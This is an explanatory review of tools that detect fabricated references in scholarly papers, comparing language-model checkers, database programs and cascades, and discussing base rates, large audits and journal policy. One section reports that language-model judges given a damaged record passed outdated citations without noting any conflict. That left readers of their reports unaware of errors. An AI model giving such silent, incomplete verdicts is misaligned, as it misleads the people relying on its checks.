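Even an answer key without factual mistakes depends on how "fabricated" is defined. "Attention Is All You Want" misquotes the title of a paper that any reader could find, so someone looking for fabricated works would want a checker to pass it, but someone correcting a manuscript would want it flagged.

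Conferences also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference, according to the rules that Kim and colleagues collected from three major 2026 meetings. Under the instructions for ICML, a machine-learning conference, a reference is hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a remotely similar title. A wrong venue, a swapped author list or a few missing authors don't count. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejecting a paper without review but doesn't define them.

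Kim and colleagues measured how much the definition matters. Four of their 14 types of bad entry cite a real work inaccurately, by giving the wrong venue, presenting a preprint as a conference paper, leaving out authors without saying so, or citing a preprint with the wrong venue and year. These four types make up 139 of the 519 bad entries in a second public set, held out for testing. The researchers graded 20 checkers and combinations of checkers on this set three times, first counting the four types as bad, then removing them, and finally treating them as real works that a checker should pass.

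They ranked the checkers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. With *TP* as the number of bad references flagged, *FN* as bad references passed, *FP* as real references flagged and *TN* as real references passed:

MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect checker scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. A checker that flags 32 of 40 fabricated references and 16 of 160 real ones scores 0.66.

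| Checker | Share of the four types flagged | MCC, counted as bad | MCC, removed | MCC, counted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Database program alone | 59.7% | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 86.3% | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | 79.1% | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 79.9% | 0.397 | 0.422 | 0.322 |
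| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 25.2% | 0.427 | 0.517 | 0.459 |

The team developed the database program alongside the benchmark, so its scores are probably higher than they would be elsewhere. The program combined with Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a clear lead if the four types count as bad or are left out. If they count as real, the program does better alone, because the combination flags nearly all of them. Among the checkers that work from memory, Sonnet leads Opus in the first two cases and falls just behind it in the third, although that gap is too small to mean much. Of all 20 checkers, 12 changed rank when the four types were left out, and 16 did when they counted as real.

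Catching these four types may also require less bibliographic knowledge than it seems. A simple classifier that used no database, only features such as field length, number of authors and year, caught 38.8% of them on the same set while wrongly flagging 9.6% of real entries. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how they made the entries, most of which are altered copies of real references. The alterations leave traces that the mistakes a model actually makes might not.

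The rescoring probably understates how much the results depend on the definition. Kim and colleagues describe their other ten types as works that don't exist, but they made many of them by changing one detail of a real paper. They replaced the DOI with one that leads nowhere, invented a venue, moved the year into the future, swapped the authors for placeholder names or another paper's authors, or changed a word or two of the title. Most of these are corrupted references too, because a reader could still find the paper. ICML's instructions explicitly exclude swapped authors, yet the rescoring always counts them as bad.

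The automatic keys would also classify these entries differently from the benchmark. The title rule passes a reference if only its DOI, venue, year or authors are wrong. Naser's score also confirms it, since a correct title with either the right year or the right authors earns at least 80 points. A checker that flagged all of these entries would gain credit in the benchmark but lose it under either key. Separate results for each type of error would let readers apply their own definition of fabrication.

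## Giving the checker search tools and combining it with a database

A model that checks references from memory tends to flag real works it never learned about. Searching a bibliographic database first can turn up these works. In the tests so far, searching raises the detection rate, but it often raises the false-positive rate too. A search can miss a real work, and the model may take the empty result as proof of fabrication.

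The designs below differ in how much they leave to the model. In some, the model runs the searches and evaluates the results itself. In others, it only compares a reference with evidence another program has collected, or it checks only the references that fixed rules could not settle.

### Letting the model run the searches

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 four tools. One looks up a DOI in Crossref, and the other three search Crossref, OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv. The model reads an entry, looks for obvious faults such as a publication year in the future, and decides whether to search and what to search for. Each search returns a few records with their authors, titles, venues, years and DOIs. The model can make up to five tool calls before giving a verdict.

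In two further tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use only one tool, the researchers' own database program. It checks several databases and returns one overall result, such as "verified" or "venue mismatch". All of these tests used the benchmark's main public set of 606 bad and 513 real entries.

| Checker | Bad entries caught | Real works flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
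| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with the database program | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the database program | 99.0% | 43.1% |

With database searches, GPT-5.1 caught about 79 more bad entries and flagged about 34 more real works. It already flagged two-fifths of the real works from memory, so the searches can't have caused most of its false alarms. Oddly, they didn't remove those false alarms either, though a search should have found many of the papers. The searches did clearer harm with Sonnet. It flagged 12.7% of the real works from memory in a run from the same month (16.1% in a run four months later), and adding searches more than tripled that rate.

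Kim and colleagues blame the way the models use the results. When one database has no match, the model tends to flag the entry, even if another database would confirm it. This explanation fits the separate searches better than the database program, which combines its sources before it answers and wrongly flagged only 5.1% of real works when used alone. With that program, the researchers suspect that the models read too much into partial matches.

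The kind of material seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5.1 with the same database program had a false-positive rate of 47% on machine-learning papers, but only 4.5% on the ChatGPT references that Walters and Wilder had collected. In that collection, it also caught 97.5% of the bad references and left 22 of the 341 references undecided. The correct references there are journal articles, which databases index well, so the program rarely returned an ambiguous result. The run also had access keys for two of the databases, which may have prevented some failed searches.

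### When an empty search is evidence

An empty search counts against a reference only if the search would probably have found a real work. We can express the strength of the evidence as a ratio:

strength = P(no match | bad reference) / P(no match | real reference)

The likelihood ratio for a missing record is how many times more often fabricated references are missing from a database than real ones. A ratio of 5 multiplies the odds that the reference is fabricated by five, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The ratio is high if the database holds nearly every paper of the relevant kind, because few real papers will be missing from it. PubMed covers biomedical research, so a missing record there is almost no evidence against a computing paper.

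Kim and colleagues measured this without a model. A program searched for all 1,119 entries in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, and counted a database as having a match if it returned a title at least 85% similar. Flagging an entry when at least one database had no match caught 83.5% of the bad entries but also flagged 72.9% of the real works. Flagging only when all three had no match cut the false positives to 4.9% but caught only 25.1% of the bad entries. Flagging when at least two had no match caught 41.7% and wrongly flagged 20.1%.

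Subtracting these figures from one another gives the share of entries that were missing from exactly one, two or three databases.

| Databases with no match | Bad entries | Real works | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 27.1% | 0.6 |
| One | 41.8% | 52.8% | 0.8 |
| Two | 16.6% | 15.2% | 1.1 |
| All three | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5.1 |

More than half of the real works were missing from exactly one database. A single miss was slightly more common among real works than among bad entries, and two misses were about equally common in both. Only a miss in all three databases was a useful sign of a bad reference. Misses among real works are unsurprising, because many machine-learning conference papers have no DOI and arXiv holds only what authors choose to upload.

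GPT-5.1 can't have applied the "any one" rule strictly, since that would have flagged 72.9% of the real works and it flagged 47.8%. It may have ignored some misses, or stopped searching before it reached a database that lacked the paper.

Requiring a work to be missing from all three databases catches so few bad entries because most entries in this benchmark keep a real title. If an entry lists "Attention Is All You Need" with another paper's authors, a search still finds the real paper. To catch such an entry, the checker has to compare the record it found with the rest of the reference. A record with different authors contradicts the reference, which is usually much better evidence against it than a missing record. The researchers' database program flags an entry if none of the databases it searches has the work or if the best record contradicts the entry. On its own, the program caught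 82.0% of the bad entries.

Changes in database access can also cause false alarms if a checker treats failed searches as missing records. Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key during this experiment, so they left it out, and OpenAlex began to require a key in early 2026. A missing record is weaker evidence of fabrication for very recent papers, because databases take time to add them.

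### Dividing the work among several agents

*CiteAudit* describes a system that splits the check into separate jobs, most of them done by a language model or a search program with a narrow task. It starts from a PDF:

1. A model that can read page images finds each reference and splits it into title, authors, venue and identifier.
2. A memory component compares the reference with ones the system has already verified. If the similarity to a stored reference exceeds 0.92, on a scale where 1 is identical, the system accepts the new one without a search.
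3. Otherwise, a search component queries Google and collects text from the top pages.
4. A judge, the model Gemini 3 Flash, compares the reference with that text. If everything agrees, the system accepts the reference and stores it.
5. If not, another component retrieves records from Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI registries, and the judge decides again.

The judge accepts a reference only if every field agrees with the retrieved evidence. Writing 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement:

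verdict = title × authors × identifier × venue

One disagreement makes the product 0. The rules are strict about titles but allow for different ways of writing authors' names and differences between a preprint and its published version.

The system flags a reference only if both rounds of searching fail to confirm it, so a single empty search is not enough. The judge is also supposed to work from the retrieved pages and not from memory, which lets a person trace each verdict to its evidence.

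The memory component looks like the weak point. A title that differs from a stored one by a single word could easily score above 0.92, and the system would then accept it without searching. For example, it might accept "Attention Is All You Want" once it had verified the real paper.

The researchers tested the system on two sets of references. The first has 3,586 real references and 2,500 bad ones, made by altering titles, authors or other details of real references. The second comes from actual manuscripts and has 2,889 real references and 467 bad ones. Corrupted references count as bad in both sets. The researchers compared the system with six language models and GPTZero, a commercial detection service. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

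| Checker | Altered set: bad caught | Altered set: real flagged | Manuscripts: bad caught | Manuscripts: real flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0% | 26.2% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
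| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50.6% | 38.2% | 50.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |

On the altered set, the multi-agent system barely beat GPT-5.2, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.959 against 0.955. On the manuscript references, it was far ahead of the next best, Gemini 3 Pro, with an F1 of 0.838 against 0.571.

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first test set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second, so testing it on the first set alone would have made its flags look completely reliable. The second set's references come from manuscripts and are less tidy, with abbreviated venues and missing fields, which GPT-5.2 may have treated as signs of fabrication.

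The false-positive rates for Gemini, Mixtral, Qwen and Llama are strangely similar on the two sets, differing by no more than 0.04 percentage points. Rates from separate samples of this size would normally differ by about one point, so the manuscript test would be worth repeating independently.

The comparison also can't show how much the division of roles contributes. The multi-agent system searches for every reference that its memory component doesn't accept, whereas the researchers found that general-purpose chat systems did not reliably search even when told to. Much of the advantage could come from that difference. The labels may also favor the multi-agent system, because the researchers based them on evidence gathered by a model with web search, and the system relies on web search too.

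### Using a model only to read the reference

A more cautious design keeps the model out of the verdict altogether. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, use a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, only to split a reference into its fields. A program then looks for the closest records in Semantic Scholar and scores the best one out of 100:

score = 0.60 · title + 0.25 · authors + 0.15 · journal

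The tool labels a reference "verified" if it scores at least 80, "partial" if it scores from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it scores lower. The researchers tested it on 100 known bad references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. It labelled 66 of them likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified, so it caught 94% if partial counts as a flag and 66% if it doesn't.

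They tested no real references, so the false-positive rate is unknown. A reference scored zero if the search returned nothing. This looked like successful detection because every reference in the test was bad, but a real work that the search missed would also be flagged. The model can also split the same reference differently from one run to the next, which occasionally changes the label. The verdict is at least easy to explain, since most catches came from author lists that matched no real record, while the titles were often convincing.

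### Letting a program settle the clear cases

Kim and colleagues also tried a cascade. The database program first marks each entry as verified, hallucinated or uncertain, and only the uncertain entries go to a model, which can make up to five tool calls. In the results below, any entry that neither stage resolves counts as flagged.

| Model in the second stage | Bad entries caught | Real works flagged |
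|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.4% | 3.9% |

On the held-out public set, the cascade with Sonnet again caught 99.0% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the real ones. The researchers call these figures an upper bound because they built the program and the benchmark together, and the program's checks partly mirror the benchmark's error types.

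The cascade avoids the false alarms of the earlier designs largely because the model checks so few entries. The program settled 882 of the 1,119 entries by itself, passing 498 and flagging 384, and sent the other 237 to Sonnet. Sonnet flagged 151 of these, passed 2 and left 84 unresolved.

These counts also suggest that the model contributed almost nothing to the score. Sonnet passed only 2 of the 237 uncertain entries. Flagging all 237 without using a model would have caught about 99% of the bad entries and flagged about 4% of the real works, which is practically the same result. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than flagging all 237, because it passed 11 of them and at least 10 of those were bad.

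Flagging every uncertain entry worked well because at least 216 of the 237 were bad. An ordinary reference list contains far fewer fabrications, and many of its uncertain entries would be real works that the databases lack, so a second stage would be useful there.

A test on biomedical references is closer to that situation. It had 300 bad entries and 152 real ones, and the program could settle only 44 of the real ones. The program was built for machine learning references and relies on full author names and a single publication year, which biomedical records often don't provide. Flagging every entry it left uncertain would have meant wrongly flagging more than 80% of the real works. When Sonnet handled the uncertain entries, the cascade wrongly flagged 18.9% of the real works and caught 97.5% of the bad ones. The program alone, with uncertain entries accepted, wrongly flagged 11.2% and caught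 77.7%.

In this case the model was clearly worth including, although the test was probably an easy one. The researchers had replaced the details of each real entry with those in its Crossref record, which made the entries tidier than most references that people write.

The order of the two stages also matters. In another version, GPT-5.1 saw every entry together with the program's findings and made the final decision. It caught 84.3% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 14.4% of the real works. This was much better than GPT-5.1 alone, but the false-positive rate was nearly three times that of the program alone.

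GPT-5.1 often rejected the program's findings when they were correct. Among references that paired a real title with another paper's authors, the program caught 98.5%, while GPT-5.1 caught 44.8% from memory and 47.8% when given the program's findings. Its instructions were to treat the findings as evidence and apply its own judgement, and it seems to have dismissed many genuine mismatches as database errors. The cascade avoids this problem because it doesn't send the model entries that the program has flagged.

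### Judges that trust an incomplete record

Models can also make the opposite mistake and trust a record too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using outdated documents, not fabricated references. The documents were the Internet Engineering Task Force's technical standards, known as RFCs, whose index lists which documents have replaced which.

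The researchers chose 48 cases in which a new document had replaced an old one. For each, they wrote an answer that still cited the old document and asked four models to judge the answer. The judges saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, from which they could infer that the old one was out of date, but no sentence announcing the replacement. A judge got credit only if it gave the replacement as its reason for objecting.

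In most versions, the judges also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the line was correct, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple lookup in the same record would have caught all of them. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". They presented this damaged record in several ways, and the table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

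| What the judge saw besides the texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| "In force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| "No replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| "In force", headed as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the damaged record than with no record. Gemini caught 23 of the errors from the texts alone but only one when the record listed the documents as in force. The result was the same when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves shared 12 documents. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment, so a person reading their reports would have seen no sign of a conflict.

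The wording "no replacement recorded" is accurate even when the record is incomplete, but it hardly helped. Calling the line an unverified note or warning that the record was incomplete worked much better for three of the four judges. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5 and just short of significant for Claude, probably because Claude had fewer catches to recover. Gemma mostly kept following the record.

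The labels also led to mistakes about correct citations. Shah and colleagues had included answers that correctly cited an older document because a newer one had updated but not replaced it. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these 48 documents replaced when it saw only the texts. It made no such mistakes with the damaged record without a label, which was correct about these documents, but it made 10 with the unverified note and 8 with the warning. The labels therefore seem to have made the judge fall back on the texts without helping it recognize when to rely on the record.

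Letting the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts helped only Gemini, which used the option for 14 of the 24 errors. The other three judges each used it for 3 or fewer. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts it had not reported before, but the reply format had no category for them.

The experiment covers one set of documents and a different kind of error, so its numbers can't be applied to reference checking. But the underlying mistake looks similar. A model that flags a paper because one database lacks it and a judge that passes an outdated standard because the record lists no replacement both draw a conclusion from missing data. A checker that gives database results to a model should therefore include which sources it searched, whether each search succeeded and how well each source covers the field, not just "not found".

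## What a flag is worth in practice

A checker's precision depends on the base rate of bad references, which can be a thousand times higher in a chatbot's answer than in a journal's archive. A checker that is useful on chatbot answers can therefore be useless on the archive.

### Precision at different base rates

Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the two most accurate models working from memory in the benchmark by Kim and colleagues. On the main public set, it flagged 90.6% of the bad entries and 15.4% of the real ones.

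The precision formula is easier to apply as odds. With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives the odds that a flag is right:

odds = (*d* / *f*) · (*b* / (1 − *b*))

precision = odds / (1 + odds)

For Opus, *d* / *f* is 0.906 / 0.154, or about 5.9, so a flag multiplies the odds that a reference is bad by 5.9. If 40% of the references are bad, the odds start at 0.67 and rise to 3.9, which is a precision of about 80%. If 2% are bad, they start at 0.02 and rise only to 0.12, which is a precision of about 11%. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 references.

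| Base rate | Bad references flagged | Real references flagged | Precision | Flags to look up per bad reference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,624 | 924 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 181 | 1,509 | 11% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,538 | 0.6% | 171 |

A base rate of 40% is typical of references that models write from memory. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic rate for a conference. Three of the four large audits of published papers described below found rates below 0.1%. Opus's flags are more often right than wrong only if the base rate is above 14.5%.

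Unlike a flag, a pass from Opus is less reliable when bad references are more common. At a base rate of 40%, about 7% of the references it passes are bad, so anyone who needs a clean list from a chatbot should look up the passed references too. At a base rate of 0.1%, only about one passed reference in 9,000 is bad.

The next table gives the formula's results for other checkers from the same benchmark. The first row is the cascade, whose figures are an upper bound.

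| Checker | Precision at 40% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 35% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 11% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The order is the same in every column because it depends only on *d* / *f*. Gemini has higher precision than Opus but flags so few entries that it misses more than half of the bad ones. Kim and colleagues recommend a low false-positive rate when reviewers have little time. They prefer a high detection rate when a missed fabrication would do serious harm, or when people will check the flags anyway.

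A checker's precision can also change without notice. In a run four months earlier, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the real entries in the same set. With the same detection rate, its precision at a 2% base rate would have been about 20%, nearly twice the later figure.

### How rare bad references are in published papers

Reports often give the share of papers with at least one bad reference, which is much higher than the share of references that are bad. For example, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three computational-linguistics conferences, in which the share with fabricated references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. If every 2025 paper had 40 references and each affected paper had one fabrication, the base rate of fabricated references would be only about 0.065%.

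The 739 bad references that Xu and colleagues confirmed by hand appeared in 604 of 56,381 papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

A larger audit appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, examined nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They checked only the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, in several steps:

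1. A program retrieved the record behind each identifier and flagged the reference if the two didn't match.
2. Another filter removed errors caused by parsing.
3. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed references that looked like loosely worded versions of real titles.
4. The system searched four databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of them had it.

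The system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers assessed 500 entries without seeing the system's labels. Measured against their verdicts, the system's precision was 91%. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.71 on a version of kappa for more than two judges, so even people who could search for the references did not always reach the same verdict.

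The same team published a second audit in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October 2026. It covered 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). The system checked 21.6 million references with a DOI and classed 1,135 as fabricated, in 619 papers. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 and confirmed 85.8%. The audit measured how common fabricated references were but did not establish what caused each case, as Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* points out.

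The table below compares the three audits. For the last two, it assumes that the share confirmed in the sample applies to every flag.

| Audit | References checked | Flags | Flags confirmed | Bad references found per million | False flags per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million | 2,530 | 29% | 336 | 814 |
| *The Lancet* | 97.1 million | 4,046 | 91% | 38 | 4 |
| PNAS | 21.6 million | 1,135 | 86% | 45 | 7 |

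Opus, working from memory, would wrongly flag about 154,000 references per million. On the *Lancet* collection, that would be about 15 million false flags, or roughly 4,000 for every fabrication it caught among those the audit found. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said the team's greatest technical difficulty was that, with so many references, even a tiny false-positive rate produces a mass of false alarms.

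Screening an archive can therefore work, but it requires a false-positive rate thousands of times lower than Opus's. The *Lancet* audit achieved this by flagging a reference only if its identifier led to a different work and its title was in none of the databases. Such strict conditions must miss some fabrications, but the team's validation didn't measure how many.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated the overall rate of hallucinated references without classifying individual ones. They measured the share of references with no matching title before language models came into wide use, treated that as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to hallucination. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of social-science and law papers. Only SSRN comes close to the 2% that Kim and colleagues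 assume. At PubMed Central's rate, about 1.6% of the references Opus flags would be fabricated.

The *Lancet* audit, which also covered PubMed Central, found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the other estimate.

Much of the gap probably comes from the *Lancet* audit's reliance on PubMed numbers. An invented work has no number of its own, so the audit could catch it only if a person or program had attached another paper's number to it. The audit left out the 23% of references that had no number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that the most blatant fabrications are likely to be in this group. The reader cited a materials-science article, outside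 the audit's scope, that appeared to contain at least nine.

The higher estimate may also include some real works. A 2025 paper that cites recent work will have more unmatched references than an older paper whose references have had years to be indexed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by also searching Google Scholar, and they consider their estimate a lower bound.

### How the references differ

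The precision formula uses the same detection rate and false-positive rate for every kind of material. But both rates are likely to differ between a chatbot's answer and a published paper, because the references differ.

Many of the bad references in a chatbot's answer cite real works but contain errors. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 43% of GPT-3.5's references to real works contained substantive errors, as did 24% of GPT-4's. Before a paper is published, its authors, reviewers and editors have a chance to remove obvious fabrications. The fabrications that remain should be harder to detect on average, although some crude ones get through. Xu and colleagues found a NeurIPS 2025 paper that cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, a nonexistent article with a generic title and author names.

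Of the 739 bad references that Xu and colleagues confirmed, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details. Real works with wrong details probably make up a larger share than this, because their program compared only titles.

The real references differ too. A model working from memory mostly cites well-known papers, which another model is likely to recognise. Researchers also cite websites, reports and obscure articles, and they shorten titles. The *Lancet* audit gives the example of "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", short for the much longer title of a real article about people with intellectual disabilities. A checker that doesn't recognise the article could easily mistake the reference for a fabrication.

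New papers cause further false alarms. Kim and colleagues gave their models 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, many published after the models' training ended. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of these, compared with 41.1% of the older papers in the main set. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about 7% of both sets in runs from the same month, so the problem doesn't affect every model. Manuscripts submitted today usually cite recent work, so many checkers would have even lower precision than the base rate suggests.

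### Five released tools

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) of GESIS, a German social-science institute, tested five reference-checking tools that anyone can use. They checked 104 references from three scholarly documents by hand and found 33 bad ones. They counted corrupted references as bad, including some with a wrong DOI or publication status. All five tools search bibliographic databases, and one of them, RefChecker, also uses a language model to search the web when a reference looks suspicious.

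The rates below are calculated from the published counts. In the test, 32% of the references were bad, so the last column shows the precision recalculated for a base rate of 2%.

| Tool | Bad references flagged | Real references flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% | 3.8% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% | 3.8% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% | 4.3% |
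| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% | 1.9% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% | 3.8% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the real ones. HalRef flagged real references about as often as bad ones, so its flags carried no information in this test. The other four tools had almost the same precision despite very different detection rates. At a conference where 2% of references were bad, more than 95% of the flags from any of these tools would be false alarms.

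The test is too small to rank the best tools, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. The documents may also have suited some tools better than others. HalRef, for example, is designed for PDFs in the format of one family of computational-linguistics conferences, and HalluCiteChecker searches only databases that are strongest in computing and related fields. Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and limits on database access. They consider the tools useful for first screening but recommend checking every suspicious result by hand.

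### What venues do with flags

Some conferences already screen for fabricated references. According to Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026 ran an automatic checker on its submissions and rejected papers without review if they contained confirmed hallucinations. The conference also reported a significant false-positive rate. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them. According to the headline of a 2026 *Nature* news article they cite, researchers who use hallucinated references will "face arXiv ban".

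Venues must confirm a flag before imposing penalties like these. At Opus's false-positive rate of 15.4%, a paper with 40 references, all of them real, would receive about six flags on average. If the errors were independent, its chance of receiving none would be roughly 0.1%, and only 22% even at the cascade's rate of 3.7%. A venue that rejected every paper with a flag would therefore reject most papers by honest authors.

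Without dedicated checks, most fabricated references get through. Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But far more manuscripts were accepted than rejected, so an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references still appeared on arXiv. The researchers also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

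Publishers vary in how they treat bad references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with bad references to the authors, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are bad or if the bad ones seriously affect the paper. PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent and the author's institution has to decide whether there was intent.

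Experts also disagree about whether to retract papers that are already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees with Resnik and favours a correction when one or two incidental references are fabricated, as in most of the affected papers.

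The number of fabrications in a paper seems relevant, because a few papers have far more than the rest. In one paper from the *Lancet* audit, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. In the PNAS audit, 27 papers accounted for more than a third of the fabricated references. But publishers have rarely acted so far. More than 98% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had received neither a correction nor a retraction when the team checked.

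### Screening and accusation

The case for automatic screening is that people often fail to check references properly. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of 94 researchers admitted to copying bibliographic entries without checking them, and 76.7% of the 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Of all respondents, 70.2% strongly favoured automatic checks in submission systems and 3.2% opposed them. The sample is small, and because the answers are self-reported, careless habits may be even more common.

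Checking before peer review also limits the harm from a false alarm, because the author can reply with a link to the work. If the mistake is real, the author can correct it before anyone relies on it. Topaz became interested in the subject after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. The chatbot inserted a fabricated reference, which Topaz missed despite checking the list, and the journal's editor caught it.

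Sending flags to the authors first may be the only practical way to handle them. A conference with 5,000 papers of 40 references each has 200,000 references. If nearly all were real, Opus would wrongly flag about 30,000 and the cascade about 7,400. Checking Opus's flags would take sixteen people about a year at the pace of the manual review by Xu and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues describe a flag as an accusation against a named author, and at realistic base rates most of these accusations are false. They therefore recommend treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, not as a finding. Their own tool sends a reference to a person when only one database lacks it. Researchers who cite regional journals, very new papers or work in other languages will probably receive more false flags than others.

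Confirming that a reference is fabricated doesn't show how it got into the paper. The *Lancet* audit lists three possible sources: paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI tools. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the medical review organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the audit's published methods left out considerable detail. She said that confidence in its findings depends on how the team validated the system and corrected its errors. Confidence in penalties based on an automatic check depends on the same things, so a venue that wants to impose them should at least publish the checker's error rates on its own kind of papers and ask the author for a copy of the disputed work before deciding.
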